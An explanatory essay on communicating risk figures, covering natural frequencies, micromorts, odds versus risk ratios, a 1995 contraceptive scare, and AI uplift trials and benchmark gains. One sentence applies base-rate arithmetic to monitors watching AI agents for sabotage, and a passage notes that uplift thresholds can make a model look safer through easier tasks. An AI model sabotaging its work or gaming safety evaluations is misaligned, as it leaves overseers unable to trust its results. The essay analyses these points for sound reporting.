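Many guides recommend replacing percentages with "natural frequencies" because people understand them better. This advice is sound for one kind of problem, where the reader has to combine how common something is with the result of an imperfect test.

For example, suppose a disease affects 2% of people. A screening test detects 90% of those who have it, but also wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. What is the chance that someone with a positive result is ill? Many people guess something near 90%. In natural frequencies, the same information looks like this:

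- Of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease, and 18 of them test positive.
- Of the other 980 people, 49 also test positive.

That makes 67 positive results, 18 of them from people who are ill, so the chance is 18 ÷ 67, or 27%. With percentages, the reader has to calculate (0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05), which gives the same answer.

The counts are easier because they already include the base rate, which is how common the disease is. The test wrongly flags 49 people and correctly flags only 18 because far more people are healthy than sick. The 90% and 5% are percentages of different groups, so the reader has to multiply each by the size of its group. The same arithmetic applies to software that monitors AI agents for sabotage. If sabotage is rare, most alarms will be false even when the monitor is quite accurate.

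A single probability has no second number to combine it with, so writing "2%" as "20 in 1,000" doesn't save the reader a calculation. Ancker and colleagues therefore reserve the term "natural frequencies" for sets of numbers like the ones above. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, on explaining the risk of broken bones, applies the term more loosely to any statement of the form "X out of 100 people like you" and says that such statements are consistently easier to understand than percentages. The 2025 reviews don't support that claim for single probabilities.

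Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a review of 35 studies published up to 2007, found that people understood natural frequencies better than percentages by 0.69 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who saw natural frequencies would outscore someone who saw percentages about 69% of the time. But all the studies behind that comparison concerned diagnostic or screening tests. Even with natural frequencies, only 24% of people can solve such problems, according to a paper by Weber, Binder and Krauss in the collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019).

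### Micromorts, nines and log-odds

The next table converts three of the medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100 into special units. The medians come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its public survey.

| Median | Per 1,000 | Micromorts | Nines of safety | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 3% | 30 | 30,000 | 1.52 | −3.48 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 3.8 | 3,800 | 2.42 | −5.57 |
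| Public, 1 in 30 million | 0.000033 | 0.033 | 7.48 | −17.22 |

The main weakness of fixed denominators is that no single one gives readable numbers for all three estimates. As the first numerical column shows, a rate per 1,000 works well for the first two but is useless for the third. For probabilities as low as 1 in 30 million, "1 in X" may be the least bad format.

A micromort, a unit proposed by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Because the denominator is fixed, larger numbers mean larger risks, and small risks can be added. The unit offers a vivid way to compare AI with familiar dangers. The lifetime risk of being killed by lightning, 1 in 300,000, is 3.3 micromorts. A 3% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100, if spread evenly over time, is about one micromort a day for everyone alive.

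For a catastrophe, though, micromorts leave out the most important fact, which is that the deaths would happen together. If each of eight billion people faced an independent 3% chance of death, about 240 million would almost certainly die. With a 3% chance of extinction, either everyone dies of it or nobody does. The risk is 30,000 micromorts per person in both cases.

On Terence Tao's "nines of safety" scale, by contrast, a higher number means less risk. As with the bridge standard, the number depends on the period. A 3% risk over 78 years is 1.52 nines for the whole period, or 3.41 nines for each year. As long as the risk stays small, each tenfold increase in exposure removes about one nine.

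Adding people reduces the number of nines in the same way if each person faces a separate risk. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing each participant (four nines), the chance that at least one of 1,000 participants dies is about 9.5%, which leaves one nine. For 10,000 participants, subtraction would leave zero nines, but the correct figure is 0.2 because the chance of at least one death is no longer small. Extinction risk loses no nines as the population grows, because a single event would kill everyone.

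One objection to logarithmic scales is that lay readers misread them. Someone who sees safety rise from two nines to three may take it for a 50% improvement, when the risk has fallen by 90%. Interviews for the COVID-19 study suggested that a logarithmic risk scale could mislead people or seem untrustworthy. In five findings from the 2025 review, risks seemed larger on a logarithmic number line than as plain numbers. But those number lines also showed other risks for comparison, so it is unclear which feature was responsible.

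The public already copes with earthquake magnitudes and decibels, which are logarithmic like nines, but people learn those scales from experience. They know roughly what a magnitude 7 earthquake does to a city, but they have no such experience with 1.52 nines of safety from extinction. Nines also describe the chance of avoiding a bad outcome. In four of the eight findings that tested this framing, people judged the outcome less likely when they read the chance of avoiding it, and the other four found no effect. A writer who wants to use nines can print "99.9% safe, or 1 failure in 1,000" beside them.

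Neither of the 2025 reviews lists micromorts, nines or log-odds among the numerical formats it covers, so the reviews provide no evidence that lay readers understand log-odds. An analyst who calculates in log-odds should convert the result to a percentage before publishing it.

### Rewriting one AI risk figure

A newspaper might summarize the tournament's result as "Experts see a 3% risk from AI by 2100." This leaves out what event the experts were predicting and how much they disagreed. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, similarly criticizes the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify whose chance this is. The guide offers "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" as a better version, which adds a group and a period.

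A better version of the AI figure would be:

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 30 in 1,000 (3%), and the median superforecaster at about 4 in 1,000 (0.4%). Extinction here means that the world population falls to 5,000. For comparison, about 10 in 1,000 Americans die in car accidents.

All three rates have the same denominator, so readers can easily see that the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' and three times the rate for car accidents. Both estimates appear because either one alone would suggest that forecasters agree.

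The comparison with car accidents is optional. Most of the evidence suggests that giving readers the chances of other events doesn't change how likely a risk seems to them, and people interviewed for the COVID-19 study generally found comparisons with other causes of death unhelpful. The comparison may still help readers here judge the size of the number, but it also puts a measured frequency next to an opinion. A 3% forecast would look enormous beside the chance of being killed by lightning and trivial beside the chance of dying of heart disease, so a writer who includes a comparison should choose a risk of similar size.

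The period can also affect how large a risk seems. The same 3% is about 4 in 10,000 a year if the risk is constant. One study found that adding a very long interval to a 1-in-X risk ("1 case every 3,500 years") made it seem less threatening, while a shorter interval had no effect. It is safest to publish the period the forecasters were asked about, since they never said the risk was constant.

Some figures can't be rewritten in this way because the question left out necessary information. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports the answers to another question from the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The question asked about the same outcome but gave no end date. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Nobody can convert either figure into a risk by 2100, because some respondents may have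 been thinking of 2050 and others of the year 3000.

Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. People who ask a chatbot about the risk are therefore likely to get a figure near 10% and may not learn how divided experts are. A published range would show them that disagreement.

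### Where the medical evidence may not apply

A patient who hears that a drug harms 3 in 100 people can picture those people, and the patient's own chance comes from a count of actual cases. A one-off catastrophe has no such population, so readers who see "30 in 1,000" could easily think that AI will kill 30 people in every 1,000. An icon array with three red human figures among 97 gray ones would encourage this mistake, because each figure would have to stand for a possible future, with everyone dead in three of the hundred. A plain percentage may therefore be the safer choice for AI forecasts, even though medical readers do equally well with percentages and frequencies.

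The only population a 3% forecast could legitimately refer to is all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 3%. About 3 in 100 of those events will happen. Weather forecasters can check this within months, but nobody can check it for forecasts of extinction.

Medical experiments also mostly concern dangers to one person, often with probabilities between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5. They measure how people react to a number within minutes of reading it, and seldom what people do later. The 1-in-X effect seems quite general, since it appears with malaria, hepatitis and pregnancy, and these limits don't show that it disappears when the subject is AI. But its size could be very different for a danger that readers have already argued about.

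Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, conclude that no format is best for every purpose and that communicators must first decide what they want readers to be able to do. For AI risk, perhaps the first goal should be for readers to know what the number refers to, something the medical studies rarely had to test.

There may be no experiment yet that shows readers the same AI risk figure in different formats. The 2022 extinction survey varied how people gave their own estimates, not how they read someone else's. Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could randomly show people the experts' estimate as 3%, 30 in 1,000 or 1 in 33, each with or without an icon array, then ask how likely extinction seems and what the 30, or the three red icons, stand for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference about half as large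 as the one in the malaria experiment, they would need roughly 175 readers for each version, or about 1,050 in all.

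## Stating a change in risk

Claims about AI risk often compare two probabilities, such as the chance that someone completes a dangerous task with an AI model's help and the chance without it. Researchers call the difference uplift. A report that gives only the ratio ("AI doubles the risk") leaves out how large either probability is, and readers tend to find the ratio more impressive than the difference.

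### Four measures on one pair of figures

Cochrane explains the measures using the example of a drug for weak bones. The drug lowers the share of people who break a hip within three years from 10% to 5%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 10% − 5% | 5 percentage points | 5 fewer fractures per 100 people |
| Risk ratio | 5 ÷ 10 | 0.50 | Half the risk, or a 50% relative reduction |
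| Odds ratio | (5 ÷ 95) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | 0.47 | 53% lower odds |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.05 | 20 | 20 people take the drug for three years to prevent one fracture |

The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the risk difference, so it also depends on the period. If the drug halved a risk of 0.1% instead of 10%, the risk ratio would still be 0.50, but the difference would shrink to 0.05 percentage points and the number needed to treat would rise to 2,000. An advertiser could write "cuts fractures by 50%" in both cases.

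### Relative changes look larger

Cochrane's review of statistical formats compared three ways of stating a reduction in risk. The figures below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favor the format named first.

| Comparison | Understood better | Seemed larger | Persuaded more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction against risk difference | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
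| Risk difference against number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.66 means that about 68% of the time, someone who sees the relative reduction will be more persuaded than someone who sees the difference. The effect on perceived size is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.79. Health professionals reacted much like everyone else. None of the studies involved policymakers, and none of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards.

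In some studies, stating a treatment's benefit in relative rather than absolute terms had a very large effect. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 57% of patients chose a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms and 15% when they read it in absolute terms. In another, 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective after reading the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% after reading the absolute reduction.

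The Making Numbers Meaningful project found the same pattern in a larger literature. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 findings on whether a relative reduction makes people more inclined to act than a pair of probabilities does. Fourteen showed that it does, and three showed no significant effect. Six of seven findings showed that the number needed to treat makes people less inclined to act than other formats do. The wording of an absolute change also affects how people react. They worry less about a side effect described as affecting "3 more" people on top of 10 in 100 than about one described as raising the rate from 10 in 100 to 13 in 100.

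A format that persuades more people doesn't necessarily mislead them, since the extra people could be right to act. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), by the same team, found weak evidence that relative reductions help people pick the most effective of several treatments and that pairs of percentages help them work out the absolute difference. Perhaps each format is best for the question it already answers.

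Farmer and colleagues tested how readers of a real news story interpret a relative risk. In March 2019 the BBC's website published two versions of an article about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One reported that eating more mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%. The other gave the rates, which were 19 per 100 for people who ate fewer mushrooms and 9 per 100 for those who ate more. Among the 1,093 readers analyzed, those who had seen only "50%" had to estimate the two rates, and their median errors were 11 and 6 per 100. Those who had seen the rates had to recall them, and their median errors were zero.

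People naturally recall a number better than they guess it, and a newspaper that prints only a ratio makes its readers guess the rates. Their median guesses, 17 and 9, were nearly right, although 97% of individuals were wrong. The accuracy of the medians probably depends on the subject, because many people have some idea of how common memory problems are, but hardly anyone knows how often amateurs succeed at dangerous laboratory work. Readers found the version with rates just as interesting and easy to understand, so editors gain little by leaving the rates out.

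Farmer and colleagues asked readers who saw the rates to give the relative reduction. The most common answer was 10%, which is the difference in percentage points, but the correct answer was 53%. The researchers acknowledge that the question was ambiguous, but the answers show how easily people confuse the two measures.

### The pill warning of 1995

In October 1995 the British Committee on the Safety of Medicines warned doctors and pharmacists that "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot in the deep veins, as the BBC later recounted. The doubling was relative to other contraceptive pills. It came from three separate studies and was probably at least roughly right. Hollander reports in *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link Between Third-Generation Pills and Venous Thromboembolism* that a later analysis of a large British database also found a higher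 risk. After many women gave up the newer pills, pill users had fewer clots than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

The newer pills doubled the risk of a clot, but that risk was tiny. NZ Skeptics' *A Bitter Pill?* (2000) estimates that clots kill about 1 in 250,000 pill users a year, assuming that 1 clot in 50 is fatal. That implies about one clot a year for every 5,000 users. If this is the rate on the newer pills, they cause one extra clot a year per 10,000 women. If it is the rate on the older pills, the newer ones cause one extra per 5,000. So between 5,000 and 10,000 women would have to switch back for a year to prevent one clot, and between 250,000 and 500,000 to prevent one death.

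Stopping contraception could be more dangerous than staying on the newer, third-generation pills. The Independent's *A bitter pill to swallow* reports that the risk of a clot during pregnancy is twice the risk on these pills. That makes it about four times the risk on the older pills. The article also quotes a critic who said the health department could have presented the research as good news, because it showed the pill to be safer than people had thought. A ratio depends on the comparison group, which here determined whether the news was good or bad.

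The BBC reports that many thousands of women changed pills or stopped taking them, and that an 8% rise in abortions the following year is attributed to this. It is less clear how much of the rise the warning caused. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found that the number of women prescribed the pill hardly changed and that most of the change was women switching from newer to older pills. Mistakes during the switch could have led to some pregnancies, and the study recommends warning women about that danger.

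Timing was a problem as well as the word "doubled". According to Mansour and Szarewski (1999), many doctors received the official letter only after the media had reported the story. In The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, the Chief Medical Officer defended the decision on grounds of public health and women's safety, which is a fair defense of telling women about the risk. A woman who can easily change to an equally effective pill may sensibly avoid even a 1-in-10,000 risk. But to decide whether to stop contraception altogether, she also needs to know how large the risk is and how it compares with the risk from pregnancy.

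### Sixty percent of the referrals

In the second case, a journalist mistook an odds ratio for a risk ratio. For *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (1999), Schulman, Berlin and colleagues asked 720 doctors at two medical conferences to assess a patient with chest pain. Each doctor watched one recorded interview, in which an actor followed a script. The researchers varied the patient's race, sex, age and medical details, and assigned the cases at random. The doctors then decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, in which a specialist threads a thin tube into the heart.

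Doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. The rates were also 90.6% for white patients and 84.7% for black patients. After adjusting for the other details, the odds ratio was 0.6 in each comparison, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 0.9. The women's referral rate was 93% of the men's, but *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), a news report, said that women "received 60% of the referrals given to male patients."

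| Women compared with men | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 84.7% − 90.6% | −5.9 points |
| Risk ratio, referral | 84.7 ÷ 90.6 | 0.93 |
| Risk ratio, no referral | 15.3 ÷ 9.4 | 1.63 |
| Odds ratio, unadjusted | 0.93 ÷ 1.63 | 0.57 |

Instead of the incorrect "40% less likely", the headline could have said that women were 7% less likely to get a referral or 63% more likely to be turned away.

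The averages also hid that only black women had lower odds of referral than white men (an odds ratio of 0.4). When the researchers looked at race and sex together, black men and white women had the same odds as white men. The referral rates imply that doctors referred about 79% of black women and 91% of everyone else. The news report said that black women received "just 40% of the referrals of white men." Their referral rate was actually 87% of the rate for white men, which is still a difference of 12 percentage points between patients with the same symptoms. However, the test for whether the gap differed between groups fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.06).

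### Why odds ratios exaggerate when an outcome is common

Write p₀ for the probability in the comparison group and p₁ for the probability in the other group. Then

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] = (p₁ ÷ p₀) × [(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)].

If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the outcome in the two groups, the odds ratio is the risk ratio, p₁/p₀, multiplied by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁). When the outcome is rare in both groups, this second factor is close to 1 and hardly matters. When the outcome is common, a small change in its probability is a large proportional change in the small chance that it doesn't happen, so the second factor matters more. The factor is above 1 when p₁ is higher than p₀ and below 1 when p₁ is lower, so the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio unless the two groups are equal.

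Anyone who knows p₀ can convert an odds ratio back:

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio).

| Rate in the comparison group | Risk ratio when the odds ratio is 0.6 | Risk ratio when the odds ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 1.07 |

Researchers publish odds ratios largely because logistic regression, the standard method for adjusting a yes-or-no outcome for other variables, produces them. The conversion is only approximate for an adjusted odds ratio, but it would have prevented the mistake about referrals.

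### A trial with laboratory novices

AI trials produce both rare and common outcomes, so the same distortion can appear within a single study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from three leading companies. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks relevant to misuse. The preregistered main measure was completing three core tasks, including cell culture.

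| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.78 (0.20 to 3.0) |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) | 1.79 (0.92 to 3.46) |

Brackets show 95% intervals. Hong and colleagues published the rates, the risk ratios and the first risk ratio's interval. The other figures were calculated from the counts using standard approximations. For the rare outcome, the risk ratio and odds ratio are nearly equal. For cell culture, a writer could truthfully report either a 25% higher success rate or 79% higher odds, but many readers would think the second figure described a much bigger effect.

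The main result is compatible with anything from a large fall in the success rate to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A headline such as "AI cuts novices' success by 21%" would be arithmetically correct but based on a difference of one person.

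The number needed to treat doesn't work here because the interval for the difference includes zero, where the number is infinite. At one end of the interval, one extra person fails for every 10 who get AI, and at the other, one extra person succeeds for every 14 or 15.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The trial suggests a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025, though more recent models could have a different effect.

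### A threshold of 2.8 times

In 2025 Anthropic included a smaller trial in its safety evaluation of Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

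The primer *Claude 4* reports that the control group averaged 25% ± 13% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times, close enough to its threshold of 2.8 that the company could not rule out the need for stricter protections. It released the model with those protections, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had an uplift of 1.70 times.

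These percentages are scores for written plans. A score of 63% doesn't mean that 63% of people succeeded, and a plan with 2.5 times the score isn't necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work. An odds ratio of scores is even harder to interpret. Readers can still calculate all three measures, but the intervals depend on what "± 13%" means.

| If ± 13% is | Difference: 38 points | Ratio: 2.5 | Odds ratio: 5.1 |
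|---|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation among nine people per group | 25 to 51 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 2.7 to 9.6 |
| The 95% margin of error of each average | 20 to 56 | 1.4 to 4.4 | 2.1 to 12 |
| The standard error of each average | 2 to 74 | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.9 to 29 |

These are rough 95% intervals, but the interval for the ratio includes 2.8 on every reading. The trial was too small to show whether the model was above or below the threshold, so Anthropic's caution was reasonable.

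A threshold written as a multiple also depends on the control group's score. If the people without AI had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been exactly 2.8 times their score. A 2.5-point difference in a group of about nine could easily come from chance or from recruiting slightly weaker participants. The next table applies the same multiple to other control groups.

| Control group's score | Score needed for 2.8 times | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
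|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 28% | 18 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 70% | 45 | 7.0 |
| 35% | 98% | 63 | 91 |
| 40% | 112% (impossible) | – | – |

Once the control group scores above 35.7% (1 ÷ 2.8), even a model that helps everyone write a perfect plan can't reach the 2.8× threshold. An evaluator could therefore unintentionally make a model look safer by choosing an easier task or more skilled participants.

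The format of a test matters for the same reason. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working on computers, used tests ranging from multiple-choice questions to long programming tasks. Guessing on a question with four options and one right answer gives an average score of 25%, so a model can raise that score at most fourfold. On a programming task that almost nobody can do unaided, the multiple could be in the hundreds. An average of these multiples across tests would mostly reflect how hard each test was for the control group.

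### When a ratio is the better measure

Ratios are often more useful for applying a result to a different group of people. If the bone drug halves everyone's risk, a 2% risk falls by 1 percentage point and a 20% risk falls by 10. Doctors can calculate both reductions from the ratio and each patient's own risk, but the trial's difference of 5 points would be wrong for both patients.

Expectations for the novice trial also agreed more closely as ratios than as differences. The researchers planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a separate panel of experts and superforecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. These are increases of 21.6 and 15 percentage points, or ratios of 2.1 and 2.3. Both groups were wrong about the result, so their agreement shows only how people think about such effects.

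The same reasoning partly supports stating thresholds as multiples. Nobody knows how many people will attempt a biological attack or how often they would succeed without AI. But if AI doubles each attempt's chance of success and doesn't change how many people try, the expected number of successful attacks doubles, whatever the starting number. A 38-point difference in scores on a graded plan can't be converted directly into a change in expected attacks.

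To estimate AI's effect on a real task from its effect on a practice task, an analyst has to assume which measure of the change stays constant. Suppose AI raises success on the practice task from 25% to 63%, and the real task has a success rate of 1 in 1,000 without AI.

| Measure assumed constant | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|
| Difference of 38 points | 38.1% |
| Risk ratio of 2.52 | 0.25% |
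| Odds ratio of 5.1 | 0.51% |

The first prediction is hard to believe, but a single trial can't show which of the other two is better, or whether either is right. Running the trial on tasks of varying difficulty would let researchers check which measure changes least as the control group's success rate falls.

Absolute differences can also make an important change look trivial. In the public extinction survey, one median was 600,000 times the other, but they differed by less than 2 percentage points. Farmer and colleagues accept relative figures for severe but unlikely harms that people can easily prevent, for example by wearing a seatbelt.

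### What to report

A report on a change in risk should first give both rates, the number of people they are based on, the outcome and the period. It should then give the difference in percentage points and the ratio, each with its uncertainty interval. An odds ratio belongs in a technical table, next to the rates readers need to convert it. If a threshold is stated as a multiple, the report should also give the range of control-group rates for which it applies and an absolute score that triggers the same response when the control group does unusually well.

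For the cell culture task, the result would read:

With the internet alone, 42 of 76 novices (55%) completed the task within eight weeks. With AI models as well, 53 of 77 (69%) did. The success rate with AI models was 14 percentage points higher (95% interval: 2 points lower to 28 points higher), or 1.25 times as high (0.97 to 1.60).

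## Stating a gain in benchmark or task success

A gain in an AI model's test score is also a change from one probability to another, so the measures for a change in risk apply to it. But scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) can rise from near 0% to near 100% over a few years of successive models, and a unit that works in the middle of that range can mislead at either end.

Suppose a score rises from 90% to 95%. The model gains 5 percentage points, makes half as many errors and has 2.11 times the odds of success (19 ÷ 9). The table applies each of these changes to other starting scores.

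| Starting score | 5 points more | Half the errors | Odds 2.11 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 68% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 104% (impossible) | 99.5% | 99.5% |

When the success rate is near 100%, doubling the odds of success almost halves the errors. When it is near 0%, doubling the odds almost doubles the successes. Benjamin Todd learned this from forecasts that turned out too low, and admits in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) to not having fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%. Those jumps multiply the odds by 2.04 and 2.25. The approximation fails at higher success rates, since doubling 50% gives a perfect score, while doubling the odds gives 67%.

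### Which question each unit answers

Percentage points show how many more tasks succeed. If an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, a 5-point gain means 50 more successes, whether its score rose from 50% or from 90%.

The fall in errors shows how much the repair work shrinks. If success on 1,000 tasks rises from 90% to 95%, failures drop from 100 to 50, so the repair work halves. A rise from 50% to 55% cuts failures from 500 to 450, which reduces the repair work by only a tenth. The work of checking may not fall as fast. If nobody can tell which tasks failed, a person still has to check all 1,000, at least until errors become rare enough for spot checks.

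Log-odds show how much ability changed, provided that a logistic model describes the tasks. In that model,

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))),

so the log-odds on any task equal ability minus difficulty, and one extra unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds of every task. But this holds task by task, and a benchmark score is an average over tasks. Suppose half the tasks have difficulty −3 and the other half +3. A model with ability 0 succeeds at 95% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, for a score of 50%. With ability 1 it succeeds at 98% and 12%, for a score of 55%. The log-odds of the score have risen by only 0.2, though ability rose by 1. If every task had difficulty 0, the same gain in ability would have taken the score from 50% to 73%. Log-odds gains on two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the tasks are about equally spread out in difficulty.

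Whether progress appears to be speeding up can depend on the unit. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors in economics papers that AI systems can find. It was around 30% in early 2025, about 83% by February 2026 and 99% in July 2026.

| Change in share of errors found | Points | Missed errors | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 83%, about 11 months | +53 | 76% fewer | 12 times as high |
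| 83% to 99%, 5 months | +16 | 94% fewer | 20 times as high |

Progress slowed from about 5 percentage points a month to 3, but in log-odds it sped up from 0.22 a month to 0.60. A reader who wants to know how many errors get through needs the number missed, which out of 1,000 errors would have been 700, then 167, then 10. The 99% detection rate applies to a test with single errors, and it doesn't measure how often a system raises false alarms.

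None of these units measures effort. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott mention a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that each extra nine of reliability takes about as much work as all the earlier nines together. If that is right, each extra nine takes about twice as much work as the one before, even though the nines are roughly equal steps in log-odds.

### Guessing at the bottom, faulty questions at the top

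On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. The standard correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly:

share known = (score − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate).

If a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly when it doesn't know the answer, a rise in accuracy from 40% to 55% means that the share of answers it knows rises from 20% to 40%. The odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 1.8, but the odds of knowing the answer grow by a factor of 2.7. Below about 30% accuracy, the raw log-odds mean very little, because most of the correct answers are lucky guesses.

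Models don't always guess evenly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could match three texts to authors of different ages. Random matching gets one right on average. Three of the models averaged 0.69 to 1.05 correct matches, while reporting 73% to 88% confidence. One of these three got every match wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, against 14 expected by chance. It was making a consistent mistake, so the correction for guessing would give a negative estimate of its knowledge.

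At the top of the scale, errors in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys and a model improves from 90% to 93%. Its recorded errors fall by 30%, from 10% to 7%. But if it answered all the faulty questions correctly and was marked wrong on them both times, its real errors fell by 60%, from 5% to 2%. The faulty questions barely change the gain in points, which is 3 on the whole benchmark and 3.2 on the sound questions. A clean answer key therefore matters most when a gain is reported as a percentage fall in errors or in log-odds, two units that behave almost identically near the top.

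Even widely used tests have this problem. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models through 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found 63 wrong keys. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 98.8%, and for a model scoring 98%, more than half the answers marked wrong could be errors in the key.

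*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a bigger effect from an audit of a medical benchmark. Removing 125 flagged questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three percentage points and left their order nearly unchanged. Two models tied at 86.83% rose to 89.87% and 89.56%, so the first model's error rate fell by 23% without any change in the model. Some of that fall is probably an artifact of how questions were chosen for review. The auditor, an AI model, examined every question that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve missed, but only 60 of those that all twelve solved. Deleting mostly hard questions raises scores even if the questions are sound. Checking a random sample of the whole test would give an unbiased estimate of the score ceiling.

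### From 97% to 98% on 500 questions

Near the ceiling, a score depends on a handful of failures. A model that scores 97% on 500 questions misses 15, and one that scores 98% misses 10. The standard error of the difference, treating the two sets of answers as independent, is

√(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 500 + 0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 500) = 0.0099,

or about 1 point, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

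| Unit | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 point higher | 0.9 points lower to 2.9 points higher |
| Errors | 33% fewer | 70% fewer to 47% more |
| Odds of success | 1.5 times as high | 0.67 to 3.4 times as high |

The data are compatible with a decline in performance, even though "a third fewer errors" sounds like a substantial advance. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 3,800 questions per model.

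If both models answer the same questions, as they normally do, the analyst can instead count the questions on which they differ. The evidence for a five-question gain is strongest if the newer model fixes five failures and introduces none. Even then, if changes were equally likely in either direction, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the newer model fixes ten failures and introduces five, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 30% of the time. A report should therefore give the counts, "485 of 500, then 490 of 500", and say how many answers changed in each direction.

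*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists failure to distinguish signal from noise among the common flaws of benchmarks. This flaw is hardest to avoid when the tasks are expensive. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, announced in October that one system had solved 9 of 10 problems and another 7 of 10. Both scores were two higher than in the previous batch. But the 95% interval for 9 out of 10 runs from 60% to 98%, and the two batches contained different problems.

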